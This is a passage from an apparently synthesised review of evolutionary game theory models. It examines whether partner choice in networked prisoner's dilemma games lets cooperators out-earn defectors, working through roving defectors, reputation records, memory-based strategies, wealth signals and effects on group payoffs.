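If agents copied others at a rate proportional to the difference in payoffs, defection would spread in the five-agent network. The three cooperators who earn 1 would copy the defector, who earns 2.6, at a combined rate proportional to 3 × 1.6 = 4.8. The defector would copy the leader, who earns 3, at a rate proportional to only 3 − 2.6 = 0.4. The same network is stable, though, when agents copy their best-paid neighbour.

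The equal-payoff argument doesn't apply if agents never change strategy. In Tsvetkova's model, where types are fixed, either type could stay ahead indefinitely. In models where agents occasionally switch strategy at random, a type can survive in small numbers even though it earns less.

### What if exploitation had a cost?

When S = 0 and nothing is deducted for keeping ties, a new tie can never lower anyone's payoff, even if it links a cooperator to a defector. Eguíluz and colleagues use this to justify the rule that agents accept every new partner. If S were negative, cooperators would have a reason to refuse defectors. If they still couldn't refuse, and the settled network stayed the same, the payoff gap would be wider, because a negative S would lower only cooperators' payoffs.

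A charge per tie would make the settled state harder to sustain. At T = 1.75 without a charge, a cooperator whose partners all cooperate earns more than an exploiter if it has more than 1.75 times as many partners. With a charge of h per tie, the required ratio would be (T − h)/(R − h), which is 2 for h = 0.25 and 2.5 for h = 0.5. Leaders would need many more partners than nearby exploiters to keep their followers cooperating, and it isn't clear that the network would produce enough such leaders.

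Eguíluz and colleagues found that their results changed little when P was as high as 0.1, when agents didn't all update at once, or when everyone started with the same number of ties. Most of the results also held when agents sometimes picked new partners from among their neighbours' neighbours. But in all of these variations, a cooperator still loses no payoff by having a defecting partner.

They expect that letting cooperators replace a defecting partner with a random agent would raise cooperation further and might prevent the large collapses, but they didn't simulate it. The prediction about cooperation is plausible, given that cooperators took over in the simulations by Santos and colleagues, where both types could redirect ties. It is less certain that defectors would lose their payoff advantage. In the model by Bara and colleagues, cooperators cut their ties to defectors whenever they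 could, but defectors still earned more because they kept making new ties.

### Defectors who leave first

Exploiters in the network model keep their victims, but a defector can also exploit a partner once, leave before the partner can respond, and start again with a stranger. Hruschka and Henrich (2006), in *Friendship, cliquishness, and the emergence of cooperation*, call such agents roving defectors and cite earlier work on them by Enquist and Leimar (1993) and by Dugatkin and Wilson (1991), who named the strategy "Rover". People behaved similarly in the experiment in *Core-Periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks* (2011), where defectors very often didn't propose a new tie to a cooperator they had just exploited.

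Theorists usually study roving in models where players can leave their partners, such as that of Graser and colleagues, in which agents play in pairs and those who separate find new partners in a pool of strangers. In *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008) prove that a population in which everyone begins by cooperating is never in equilibrium. A player who defects in the first round and then leaves meets a new cooperator every time, and so earns the temptation payoff, T, in every round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this player earns 5 per round, while the cooperators earn at most 3.

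However, a roving defector's income depends on who is in the pool of available partners. Cooperators who find each other stay together, so they are rarely in the pool, while defectors always are. The pool therefore contains a larger share of defectors than the population does.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, analyse a simple case in which everyone, including defectors, leaves a defecting partner at once. Two cooperators stay together, except that chance separates them with probability ρ after each round. Let a be the share of cooperators in the pool. A defector gets a new partner from the pool every round, so it earns ba on average, where b is the benefit of having a cooperating partner. A cooperator pays c every round, and has a cooperating partner for a share q of its rounds, where

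q = a / (a + ρ(1 − a)),

because a pair of cooperators lasts 1/ρ rounds on average and any other pair lasts one. Agents copy those who earn more, so the two types can coexist only where bq − c = ba.

Zhang and colleagues use b = 3, c = 1 and ρ = 1/6. The stable solution is then as follows.

| | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 82% | 18% |
| Share of the pool | 54% | 46% |
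| Rounds with a cooperating partner | 88% | 54% |
| Average payoff per round | 1.63 | 1.63 |

Cooperators have good partners much more often, but cooperating lowers their payoff by 1 in every round, and the two effects balance exactly. The balance is stable because additional cooperators would raise the payoffs defectors get from the pool. But with fewer than about 18% cooperators, the pool contains so few cooperators that they die out.

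Coexistence requires ρ < (b − c)²/(b + c)², which is 1/4 for these payoffs. *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game* gives the equivalent condition in rounds, which is that two cooperators must expect to play more than ((b + c)/(b − c))² rounds together, or four here. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with university students, only 56% of the students' moves were cooperative, compared with the predicted 82%, partly because they often stayed with defectors when the model has them leave.

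In a population like this, defectors earn as much as cooperators but no more. *Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) shows that the exploiters of the network model would not last. It simulates 400 agents with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent always cooperates or always defects, and has a fixed rule for whether to stay after a partner cooperates and after a partner defects. Some runs start with only cooperators who never leave anyone. In these runs, defectors who keep cooperating partners and leave defecting ones, much like the exploiters of Eguíluz and colleagues, quickly spread at the cooperators' expense.

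But new agents copy strategies from the whole population, in proportion to payoff, and the victims earn very little, so their numbers fall. The exploiters then run out of agents who will tolerate them. Cooperators who leave defecting partners take over, though some defectors survive among them. This requires agents to live long enough to benefit from a good partner. Cooperation became common when agents lived for 50 rounds on average, and almost disappeared when they lived for fewer than eight.

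In Izquierdo and colleagues' simulations, unlike those of Eguíluz and colleagues, agents copy from everyone and cooperators can leave. Both differences work against exploiters, so Izquierdo and colleagues' simulations can't show which matters more.

### Waiting before cooperating

Cooperators can discourage defectors from roving by delaying cooperation with new partners. If new partners always defect on each other for the first n rounds and then cooperate, a defector must go through n rounds of mutual defection before it can exploit someone. It then earns T once, leaves, and has to wait again with its next partner, so its average payoff is (nP + T)/(n + 1). Two partners who keep cooperating with each other for a long time average close to R.

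With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a roving defector averages 5 without a waiting period, 3 with one round of waiting and about 2.33 with two. One round only brings it level with the cooperators, so it takes two to make it earn less than they do. For very patient agents, Russell and colleagues derive a general minimum of one plus the whole-number part of (T − R)/(R − P). Economists call these rounds "trust-building" or a "hazing period".

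Russell and colleagues also asked which waiting period a population would arrive at by imitation. In their model, each agent follows a fixed sequence of moves, and both agents in a pair restart their sequences whenever their moves differ. Several sequences that end in lasting cooperation are stable, but populations tend to settle on ones with more waiting than necessary, because a wider range of starting populations leads to them. All agents then earn the same, but less than they would without the extra waiting.

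Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara describe a stable mixture of agents who cooperate from the first round and agents who defect in the first round and cooperate from the second. When the two kinds meet, the initial defector exploits the cooperator and the pairing ends. In their numerical example, the mixture is stable when about 88% of agents in the pool cooperate from the start. Both kinds then earn the same over their lifetimes, because initial defectors gain from exploiting cooperators but lose potential long partnerships with them. Both also earn more than they would if everyone waited before cooperating.

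Cooperators who wait one round before cooperating with a new partner must still decide what to do if that partner then defects. Graser and colleagues compared two kinds of these cooperators: those who leave a defector, and those who stay and defect for the rest of the partnership. With b = 3, c = 1 and a probability of 0.8 that a pair survives each round, both kinds earn 1.6 per round when defectors are rare. A lone defector earns 0.48 per round against cooperators who stay and about 1.33 against cooperators who leave, because being left frees it to exploit someone else sooner. Leaving therefore raises a rare defector's payoff, but not above the cooperators' payoff.

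When defectors are common, leaving works better than retaliating, because the defectors mostly meet each other in the pool of players looking for partners. Across the settings that Graser and colleagues simulated, the option to leave raised average cooperation by 42%. That figure depends on which settings they included, but the option did not lower cooperation in any of them.

In Hruschka and Henrich's simulations, successful cooperators were wary of strangers. Each agent remembered up to three preferred partners and played a random stranger if it couldn't meet any of them. The cooperative strategies that evolved were forgiving towards preferred partners, but an agent that already had three usually defected on strangers, with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 in most settings. Hruschka and Henrich call these agents "cliquers". A group of eight could take over a population of 400 defectors,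 even when agents sometimes defected by mistake. Agents that cooperated with every stranger and left anyone who defected could not take over once such mistakes occurred.

Cliquers defect on strangers, which protects them from exploitation and lets them exploit any trusting agents they meet. These mostly cooperative agents therefore earn some of their income by defecting, so comparing cooperators with defectors shows less about who profits from whom than it would if every agent always made the same move.

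Agents in these models are cautious because they know nothing about a new partner's past. Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2012) let players write a "reference letter" confirming that a partnership had reached its cooperative phase. Partners are willing to write them even when this somewhat lowers their own payoff, and the letters shorten the waiting period.

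## What must agents know about each other for partner choice to reward cooperators?

Reference letters shorten the waiting period because a player learns something about a new partner before their first game. In most of the models so far, agents could find out what a partner was like only by playing with it, and defectors earned much of their income during those early games. Better information should therefore help cooperators. Agents could get it from a public record of everyone's behaviour, their own memories, or others' wealth.

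### A public record

Tsvetkova simulated the same population with and without a public record. The 100 agents start with two ties each on average. Some always defect, some ("altruists") always cooperate, and the rest are conditional cooperators. Conditional cooperators cooperate in the first period with a probability equal to the share of altruists, and in later periods whenever at least half of their partners cooperated in the previous one. The payoffs are T = 8, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 0. In 0.5% of cases, an agent does the opposite of what it chose.

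In every period, each agent can replace one partner who has defected, up to a limit of four partners. Without a record, agents pick new partners at random. With a record, they see what everyone did in the previous period and pick only from those who cooperated. Tsvetkova also assumes that agents cooperate more when others can see what they do. The record raises a conditional cooperator's initial probability of cooperating by 10 percentage points and lowers the share of its partners who must cooperate for it to cooperate from 50% to 45%. The lower threshold has almost no effect because an agent with at most four partners can't have a share between 45% and 50%. The record therefore affects cooperation mostly through the choice of partners.

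Tsvetkova averages an agent's payoffs over its ties in each period, so payoffs depend on the mix of partners, not their number. If a share q of a cooperator's partners cooperate, it earns 5q. A defector with the same mix earns 8q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 6q. A cooperator whose partners all cooperate earns 5, but a defector earns more than that if over half of its partners cooperate. If only 40% of a cooperator's partners cooperate, it earns 2, which defectors can earn by playing each other. So when cooperation is rare, cooperators can earn more than defectors only if defectors lose all their partners.

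For each mix of types, Tsvetkova ran 1,000 simulations of 100 periods. Without a record, dispersion grew with the share of altruists, because a defector that lost a partner could find another who knew nothing about it, and altruists kept cooperating however their partners behaved. With a record, dispersion grew with the share of defectors, because the other agents isolated them. In a simple case where a share x of agents earns nothing and everyone else earns the same amount, the Gini coefficient is x, so isolating 10% of agents gives 0.1 and isolating 40% gives 0.4.

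Correspondence, which is how closely payoffs follow cooperation, almost always improved with a record. A cooperator whose partners also cooperate earns 500 over 100 periods. A defector that earns 8 per period until it is isolated, and nothing afterwards, must last 63 periods to earn more. Defectors rarely lasted that long when there was a record, because no one who had seen a defector's last move would accept it as a partner.

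Tsvetkova also simulated agents who can't choose their partners, because the model places them in a new random network every period. The record still helped, since conditional cooperators could withhold cooperation from agents who had defected in the previous period. Dispersion, already low, fell further. The correlation between cooperating and payoff became less negative, but rarely positive. So in this model, information without partner choice makes defection less profitable, but cooperation usually still doesn't earn more.

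Tsvetkova considers the extra payoff dispersion on networks with partner choice less of a concern because persistent defectors deserve their losses. This view is easier to accept for agents whose behaviour is fixed than for agents who might have changed. Tsvetkova acknowledges that exclusion can take away defectors' chance to change, and suggests using reputation to encourage them to cooperate instead of isolating them.

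The model averages payoffs over ties, so it also leaves out any inequality that arises when a record gives some agents more partners. In simulations by Du and Fu (2011), choosing partners by reputation gave a few agents very many ties, and they became hubs that others followed. If payoffs were summed, these hubs would be much richer than other cooperators. Tsvetkova got similar patterns with a different payoff function, with more ties and with longer records, but the limit on partners prevents large hubs from forming. The results on dispersion therefore apply to settings such as project teams, where nobody can have many more partners than others.

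### When the record misleads

The record in Tsvetkova's model is free, accurate and visible to everyone. Fu, Hauert and colleagues (2008), in *Reputation-Based Partner Choice Promotes Cooperation in Social Networks*, also gave agents accurate reputations, but only local ones. An agent drops its partner with the lowest reputation and replaces it with either a random member of the population or whichever of its partners' partners has the highest reputation. Cooperation did much worse when agents switched partners without regard to reputation, and better the more often they chose replacements from their partners' partners.

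This seems to contradict Hanaki and colleagues, whose agents cooperated less when they met new partners through existing ones. But in the model of Fu and colleagues, agents know the reputations of their partners' partners and choose the best, whereas they choose strangers without knowing their reputations. The advantage of choosing partners' partners may come from this information rather than from their closeness in the network.

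Some records treat all defections alike. In Tsvetkova's model, a conditional cooperator whose two partners are both defectors will defect on them in the next period, and its record will then look just like theirs. Agents looking for a new partner will pass it over for as long as it defects, which is as long as its partners do. *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple* (2022) describes the same problem in groups. Sorting agents by merit works less well when others can judge merit only from how an agent's group did, because cooperative agents in bad groups defect to protect themselves and then look uncooperative.

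A better record would show whom an agent defected on. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) reviews theoretical work on rules for assigning good and bad reputations. Only eight of these rules, known as the "leading eight", keep cooperation stable when observers sometimes make mistakes. Under all eight, an agent with a good reputation keeps it after defecting on someone with a bad one, and an agent with a bad reputation can regain a good one by cooperating with someone who has a good one. Agents therefore need to know the recipient's reputation as well as the move.

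People get much of this information through gossip, which may be mistaken or malicious. Takács and colleagues describe a model by Gross and De Dreu in which agents combine gossip with their own experience. Choosing partners by reputation raised cooperation within the groups that formed, but made it harder for cooperation to spread across the whole population. An agent in such a population can cooperate with its own group and defect against everyone else, so whether cooperators earn more depends on whose view we use to decide who is a cooperator.

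Using information about others' reputations can also lower an agent's payoff. In *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks*, an agent that searches the whole network for a well-reputed partner loses some payoff each time it switches. It finds such a partner only with a certain probability and otherwise gets a random one. Agents who search therefore gain only if the new tie lasts long enough to make up for the loss.

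If agents can give up payoff to fake a good record, defectors have the most reason to do so. In *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment*, Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues (2018) simulated 20 agents who see how often the others cooperated in their last five rounds, as a score from 0 to 5. Any agent can raise its visible score for one round by giving up 4 units of payoff per point. A defector earns 10 from each cooperating partner (T) and a cooperator earns 7 (R), while neither earns anything from a defecting partner (P = S = 0). A defector therefore breaks even if each false point brings in 0.4 of an extra cooperating partner on average, while a cooperator needs 0.57.

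Half of the agents in the main simulations are cheaters. They defect outright 30% of the time, otherwise behave like the rest, and buy points whenever their score is below their neighbours' average. The other agents buy points only a quarter of the time. Visible scores ended up about half a point above true ones, and cooperation persisted for 100 rounds. Lozano and colleagues chose these settings to match a laboratory experiment in which cooperation survived at the expense of honest players. The simulations therefore extend that result to longer games and larger groups but don't explain why people behaved that way.

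### Remembering one's own partners

Abián and colleagues remove public records and gossip altogether. Each of their agents remembers everything its partners have done to it, but knows nothing about how they treat others. Every agent also has a fixed willingness to cooperate, A, between 0 and 1, which the paper calls Agreeableness after the personality trait. It cooperates with a given partner with probability

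f A + (1 − f) × (C + A/2) / (C + D + 1/2),

where C and D count how often that partner has cooperated with it and defected on it. The weight f sets how much behaviour depends on the agent's fixed willingness, and the rest depends on the partner's record.

When two agents first meet, the fraction equals A, so willingness alone determines the first move. If A is 0.5 and the partner defects, the fraction falls to 0.25/1.5 = 0.17. The agent then cooperates with probability 0.23 if f = 0.2, and 0.43 if f = 0.8. The probability never falls below fA, however often the partner defects. With f = 0.8, an agent whose willingness is 0.9 would cooperate at least 72% of the time with a partner that had never cooperated.

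An agent uses the same memory when it cuts ties. It gives each partner a risk score of 2D / (2D + C + 1). A defection counts twice as much as a cooperation because, after the charge of 2 per tie, being exploited loses 2 and mutual cooperation earns 1.

Each agent also has a target number of partners between 1 and 10, and cuts ties only when it has more than 80% of that number. An agent with the average target of 5.5 therefore never cuts a tie while it has four partners, even if all four always defect. Suppose it has six partners after five rounds. One has defected four times, another once, and the rest never. Their risk scores are 0.8, 0.29 and 0 respectively, and the agent cuts its tie to the first with probability 0.59 and to the second with probability 0.21.

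Memory does not affect new ties, which depend only on how many more partners the two agents want, so an agent can be linked to the same defector again. But the agent remembers how that defector behaved and will probably defect from the start. This fixes a weakness of the active-linking model with reciprocators, where a defector could return to a former victim and exploit its first move again. A defector in a large population can still exploit each stranger once.

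In simulations by Abián and colleagues, agents who were more willing to cooperate earned more only when agents gave enough attention to how their partners had behaved. Each combination of settings was simulated 20 times for 300 turns, with 30, 100 or 200 agents. In a "balanced" population of 100 agents, where willingness averages 0.5, the rank correlation between willingness and final payoff was 0.718 with f = 0.2, 0.240 with f = 0.5 and −0.748 with f = 0.8. This correlation is similar to correspondence, but it uses agents' willingness to cooperate instead of how often they cooperated.

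A short calculation helps to explain this. Suppose two agents with willingness A and B stay together for so long that their records match their true rates of cooperation, p and q. Then p = fA + (1 − f)q and q = fB + (1 − f)p, which gives

p + q = A + B and p − q = f(A − B) / (2 − f).

If A is 0.7 and B is 0.3, the more willing agent cooperates 27 percentage points more often than its partner when f = 0.8, but only 4 points more often when f = 0.2. When f is low, partners nearly match each other, so a willing agent gets back most of the cooperation it gives. The table below applies the formulas, including the charge of 2 per tie, to agents whose partner has a willingness of 0.5.

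| | f = 0.2 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated payoff per turn, willingness 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Calculated payoff per turn, willingness 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Correlation in the simulations (100 agents) | 0.718 | 0.240 | −0.748 |

With a partner of average willingness, being slightly more willing than average raises an agent's payoff if

1 − f > (T + P − R − S) / (T − P + R − S).

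With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 3/7, so f has to be below 0.57. The calculation predicts the correct sign at all three values of f, even though its agents never change partners. In this model, willing agents probably earn more mainly because their partners return their cooperation, with finding better partners contributing less.

The network data are consistent with this. Abián and colleagues measured assortment by willingness on a scale from −1 to 1. It never exceeded 0.174, and in most combinations of settings it was within 0.05 of zero. Partner choice seems to matter more for the average payoff. In the calculation, the two agents' payoffs average about 0.24 at every f. In the simulations, average payoffs were higher when agents relied more on memory, presumably because they could then drop ties that had gone badly.

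Willing agents start at a disadvantage because they cooperate with strangers more often. With f = 0.2, the correlation turned positive after about four turns in a balanced population of 200. With f = 0.5, this took 43 turns with 100 agents and 72 with 200. With f = 0.8, the correlation did not turn positive within 300 turns. In populations with low willingness and f = 0.5, it took only about ten turns, since agents soon noticed the few willing ones. Whether cooperation is an advantage in this model can therefore depend on when one measures it.

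Payoff inequality was modest when agents used both willingness and memory. With f = 0.5 and 100 agents in a balanced population, the Gini coefficient was 0.183 and no agent ended with a net loss. Abián and colleagues also tested agents that used only one of the two, averaging over the settings in which agents gained overall. With memory alone, 1.5% of agents ended with a net loss and the Gini coefficient was 0.27, compared with 11.8% and 0.43 with willingness alone.

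In hostile populations, where willingness averaged only 0.25, every agent ended with a net loss when f = 0.5 and there were 100 agents. The average payoff was −382. Agents that aimed for more partners tended to lose more. The correlation between target number of partners and payoff was −0.74, compared with 0.66 in the balanced population and 0.93 in one with high willingness.

The calculation above explains these losses too. Two agents who both cooperate at rate p each earn −1 + 3p − p² per turn, which is negative if p is below about 0.38. Memory doesn't raise the average rate of cooperation in a pair, because p + q equals A + B whatever f is. So the average tie in a hostile population has a negative payoff, and the agents would do better alone. They keep making ties because their rule sets a target number of partners regardless of payoff. Over time, the more willing agents still did better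 than the others, but only by losing less.

Abián and colleagues did not vary the four payoffs or the charge per tie, and they don't claim that their results hold for other values. The condition above suggests that the charge has little effect on whether willing agents earn more than others, since it cancels out, but that the other payoffs matter a lot. If P were 2 instead of 1, the limit on f would fall from 0.57 to 0.33, and at f = 0.5 willing agents would probably earn less than others. The model also assumes that agents never forget, never misread a partner's move and never change how much they rely on memory. Fading memories would probably reduce the gain from willingness, because agents would also forget who had treated them well.

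### Wealth as a sign of behaviour

An agent with no record or memory of another may still be able to see the other's wealth. Defectors avoid the cost that cooperators pay, so the two tend to end up with different amounts. Johnson and Smirnov (2018), in *Inequality as information*, study a strategy called COEQUALS, which looks for the agent whose earnings are closest to its own and always cooperates with it. Defectors and unconditional cooperators meet partners at random. Partnerships don't carry over from one game to the next, so cooperators can't benefit from lasting ones.

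Suppose the benefit b is 3, the cost c is 1, and a few COEQUALS agents live among defectors. At first everyone has 0, so the COEQUALS agents choose partners at random, and each probably meets a defector. Being exploited leaves them with −1, while most defectors still have 0 and those who exploited someone have 3. This loss lets the COEQUALS agents recognise each other in the second game, when they seek out partners who also have −1. They cooperate and each rise to 1. If they continue to cooperate with each other, they each have 9 after six games, far more than most defectors.

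Johnson and Smirnov ran 5,000 simulations with 200 to 400 agents, 2 to 10 games per generation, and benefits of 2, 3 or 4 times the cost. All agents began as defectors, and other strategies appeared only through rare random mutations. After 400 generations, most of the population used COEQUALS in 79% of runs. The median share of the population using COEQUALS was 88%, while defectors typically made up less than 4%. Assortment was strong, with about three quarters of all games played between two COEQUALS agents by the 200th generation.

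COEQUALS works only if agents can see the earnings of enough others. When they could see less than 10% of the population, it rarely reached a majority. Between 10% and 20%, its median share rose to 79%. The reason is that agents who see few others are less likely to see anyone else using COEQUALS. In a population of 300 where only three other agents use it, an agent that sees a tenth of the population has about a 27% chance of seeing at least one of them, whereas one that sees half has an 88% chance.

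Agents can also use information about wealth without choosing their partners. In an earlier version of COEQUALS, agents met at random, cooperated if the other had the same wealth and defected otherwise. That version also did well when agents' earnings reflected their strategies, but Johnson and Smirnov note that it produced a lot of defection because its users were often paired with defectors. Agents who choose partners by wealth can mostly avoid defectors.

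Wealth is a poorer guide where many agents cooperate unconditionally. Unconditional cooperators' earnings are similar to those of COEQUALS agents, so COEQUALS agents cooperate with them even though they also cooperate with defectors. With b = 2, the share of COEQUALS grew by about 15% per generation when 80% of agents were defectors and 10% were unconditional cooperators, but by only 1% when those two shares were reversed.

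The signal also weakens as agents play more games. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that has met m cooperating partners in k games has a total payoff of 3m − k if it always cooperated and 3m if it always defected. After one or two games, no cooperator has the same total as a defector. After three, cooperators can have 6, 3, 0 or −3, and defectors 9, 6, 3 or 0, so an agent with 6 may be a cooperator who met three cooperators or a defector who met two. With b = 2, totals can coincide after two games. This may partly explain why COEQUALS did worse at b = 2, although cooperation was also less profitable there.

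Mimics could exploit the signal to a limited degree. Johnson and Smirnov added agents who follow COEQUALS up to a randomly chosen game and defect from then on. These mimics held a majority at the end of 23% of runs, while ordinary COEQUALS won 71%. A mimic that defects too early becomes richer than the agents it has exploited, who then avoid it. Mimics would presumably do better if they knew which game was the last, because they could defect then without losing any partners. Agents who defected at random throughout did far worse, with a median share below 2%, because they often exploited each other.

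The strategy also relies on everyone starting with nothing and playing the same number of games. Neither holds in many network models. In the five-agent network from the previous section, the best-connected cooperator earns 3, the defector 2.6, and the other three cooperators 1 each. If agents chose the partner closest to them in wealth, the richest cooperator would choose the defector. Choosing rich or poor partners wouldn't work reliably either, because the defector in the four-agent network is the richest agent while it has ties to the cooperators and the poorest once they cut it off.

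Wealth can also influence behaviour, not just reflect it. In *How strategy environment and wealth shape altruistic behaviour*, Pathak, Verma and colleagues (2020) simulate 50 agents who start out rich or poor and respond both to what most of their neighbours do and to how their own wealth compares. Among mostly cooperative neighbours, with the paper's main settings, an agent 500 units richer than its neighbours' average cooperates with probability 0.46, and one 500 units poorer with probability 0.74. Pathak and colleagues reason that losing a tie hurts richer agents less, while poorer ones need their neighbours' favours. Among mostly defecting neighbours, the pattern reverses, to 0.54 for the richer agent and 0.26 for the poorer. A stranger who could see only an agent's wealth couldn't tell whether its neighbours mostly cooperated or mostly defected, and so which pattern applied.

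## Does beating defectors also make the group richer?

In the four-agent network, the cooperators overtook the defector by cutting their ties to it, and the total payoff fell from 33 to 18. Whether cutting ties usually lowers a group's total payoff depends on how much each tie adds to the total, and on what the agents at both ends do after one of them cuts it.

### What each kind of tie adds

Every tie adds both partners' payoffs to the total. The table gives the sum for one round, first in general and then for three versions of the game.

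| Tie between | In general | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Same, with a charge of 2 per side | Cost and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 2R | 6 | 2 | 2(b − c) |
| A cooperator and a defector | T + S | 5 | 1 | b − c |
| Two defectors | 2P | 2 | −2 | 0 |

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a tie between a cooperator and a defector gives the group 5, all of it to the defector, while a tie between two cooperators gives 6. If the cooperator cuts the tie with the defector, the cooperator loses nothing and the defector loses 5, so the group does too. In the cost-and-benefit version, the cooperator saves c, the defector loses b and the group loses b − c. The cut improves the cooperator's position relative to the defector in every version, but it raises the group's total only if the tie was a net loss to the pair. With the payoffs above, that requires a charge of more than 2.5 per side for each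 tie, and at 3 per side even ties between cooperators are worth nothing.

The cooperator can make up the group's loss by linking to another cooperator. Their tie adds 6, so the group ends up 1 better off than before the cut, but only if the new partner has room for an extra tie. If two cooperators each drop a defector and link to each other instead, the group loses two ties worth 5 each and gains one worth 6, so the total falls by 4. If the two defectors also link up, it still falls by 2. With the charge of 2 per side of each tie, and no new tie between the defectors, the total is 2 both before and after. The cooperators' joint payoff rises from −4 to 2, and the defectors' falls from 6 to 0.

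In the cost-and-benefit version, a cooperator adds b − c to the total payoff at each of its ties, whoever the partner is, and a defector adds nothing. The total is therefore (b − c) times the number of ties that cooperators have, counting a tie between two cooperators twice. It rises if there are more cooperators or if cooperators have more ties. If every agent keeps the same number of ties, assortment alone only moves payoff from defectors to cooperators.

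### Can the group make up the loss?

Finding a new partner takes time, and meanwhile the group goes without what the old tie was adding. Suppose a cooperator drops a defector, searches for s rounds, and then keeps a new cooperating partner for L rounds. The old tie would have added (T + S)(s + L) over that time, and the new one adds 2R × L. If the dropped defector stays alone, the group gains only if

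L / s > (T + S) / (2R − T − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the new tie must last more than five times as long as the search for the group to gain. With the charge of 2 per side, or in the cost-and-benefit version, it only has to last longer than the search. The cooperator gains much sooner, because it was earning nothing from the defector and is better off with a new cooperating partner however long the search took. Cooperators therefore have a reason to cut some ties that the group would do better to keep.

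Cooperation can spread through partner choice even when searching for a partner is slow. In one set of simulations from *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, an agent's chance of playing halved each time it refused a partner, and about 80% of agents still cooperated. When each refusal cut the chance to a tenth, 72% did. But whenever an agent missed its turn, another took its place, so the number of games stayed the same. The simulations therefore don't measure how much a group loses while its members search.

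There may also be too few cooperators available as new partners, because those who find each other stay together. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, cooperators made up 82% of the population but only 54% of the pool of available partners. Where there are no alternative partners, a cooperator can only withhold help or punish the defector. As *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* explains, neither side then gets the benefits of mutual cooperation until the defector responds by cooperating.

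Sometimes a partner is not enough, because the pair also needs something to work on. Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, simulated 100 agents who move between patches of resources and exploit them together. Small neural networks, which evolve over 1,500 generations, rank the patches for each agent and set how much it invests. An agent that invests x, on a patch with n agents where the others invest x̄ on average, earns

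F(n) × (5x + 5x̄ − x²/2),

where F(n) is 1 at the ideal number of agents and smaller at any other. Investing 5 is best for the individual, and investing 10 is best for the group. If everyone on a patch invests 5, each earns 37.5 × F(n), compared with 50 × F(n) if everyone invests 10.

When the ideal group size was two, investment above the selfish level evolved only with 50 patches or more, which is enough for everyone to work in pairs. With 25 patches, the average patch has four agents, and F(4) is only 0.14. Another partner then makes agents worse off, so they gain nothing by attracting one. Having many potential partners made things worse in this case. Cooperation also failed to evolve when the ideal group size was three or larger, since one agent's investment then has little effect on how attractive its patch is.

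Players may also prefer a safe payoff outside the game to looking for a better partner. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025), players could leave the game for a fixed payoff. This option made them more willing to enter agreements to cooperate, but many then left instead of cooperating.

The largest gains come when defectors start to cooperate. If the excluded defector in the four-agent network became a cooperator and the others took it back, the total would be 36 per round, compared with 33 before the cut and 18 during the exclusion. Relative to the total before the cut, the group loses 15 in each round of exclusion and gains 3 in each round afterwards, so here too the group comes out ahead only if the cooperation lasts more than five times as long as the exclusion.

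In the worked example of active linking, φ_CD is the share of possible ties between cooperators and defectors that exist. When half the agents cooperate, cooperators earn more than defectors if φ_CD is 0.3, and defectors earn more if it is 0.6. The average payoff divided by N is 1.08 in the first case and 1.45 in the second. If agents then copy whoever earns more, cooperators spread when φ_CD is 0.3, and the average rises towards 2.7. When φ_CD is 0.6, cooperators die out and the average falls to 0.1. Short-lived ties to defectors make the group poorer for any given mix of agents, but they can raise the share of cooperators enough to make it much richer.

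Cutting ties to defectors may also remove the contact through which they become cooperators. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on the network with punishment* (2017), defectors escape fines by leaving agents who punish and linking to cooperators who don't. More defectors then become ordinary cooperators than punishers, so these ties help cooperators spread. Avoiding defectors may also have little effect. In *Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks* (2021), cooperators move to another patch after defectors have cheated them several times in a row, but this often leaves the outcome unchanged.

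### Earning more, driving defectors out and raising the total

Cooperators can beat defectors by earning more than they do or by driving them out, but neither necessarily makes the group richer. The group can also become richer while defectors still earn more than cooperators, as happened in the network model by Eguíluz and colleagues when agents could replace ties. In the four-agent network, the cooperators got ahead but the group became poorer.

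A group can also be almost free of defectors and still be poor. In *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks*, Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues (2011) simulated a group of 100 agents. At each step, a newcomer joins and a randomly chosen agent leaves. The newcomer picks a role model, with higher payoffs making an agent more likely to be picked, and copies its strategy. It forms a tie with the role model with probability p, and with each of the role model's partners with probability q. Agents never choose to drop a partner, so the model is more about changing networks than about partner choice. They measure "prosperity" as the total payoff as a percentage of what the group would earn if everyone cooperated and had ties to everyone else.

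With b/c = 3 and p = 0.6, cooperation was most stable at about q = 0.6. Takeovers, in which the population switched from all cooperators to all defectors or back, were about a hundred times rarer than at q = 0.3 or q = 0.75. Cooperators lived in many small, separate groups, so defectors could not easily spread from one to another. But living in small groups also left cooperators with few ties and low prosperity.

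Prosperity was highest at a larger q, close to where takeovers were most frequent. There the cooperators formed one dense network, defectors invaded it, the network fell apart, and a few cooperators rebuilt it. Average prosperity can be higher in this cycle than under stable cooperation in a sparse network. As a made-up example, if all 100 agents cooperate and have four ties each, prosperity is about 4%. If they have 20 ties each but defectors dominate the network half the time, it averages about 10%.

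When payoffs have only a weak influence on whom newcomers copy, Cavaliere and colleagues can calculate how large b/c must be for cooperators to do better than defectors. In a large population with rare mutations, the condition is

b/c > (3 + 3ν + ν²) / (2ν + ν²),

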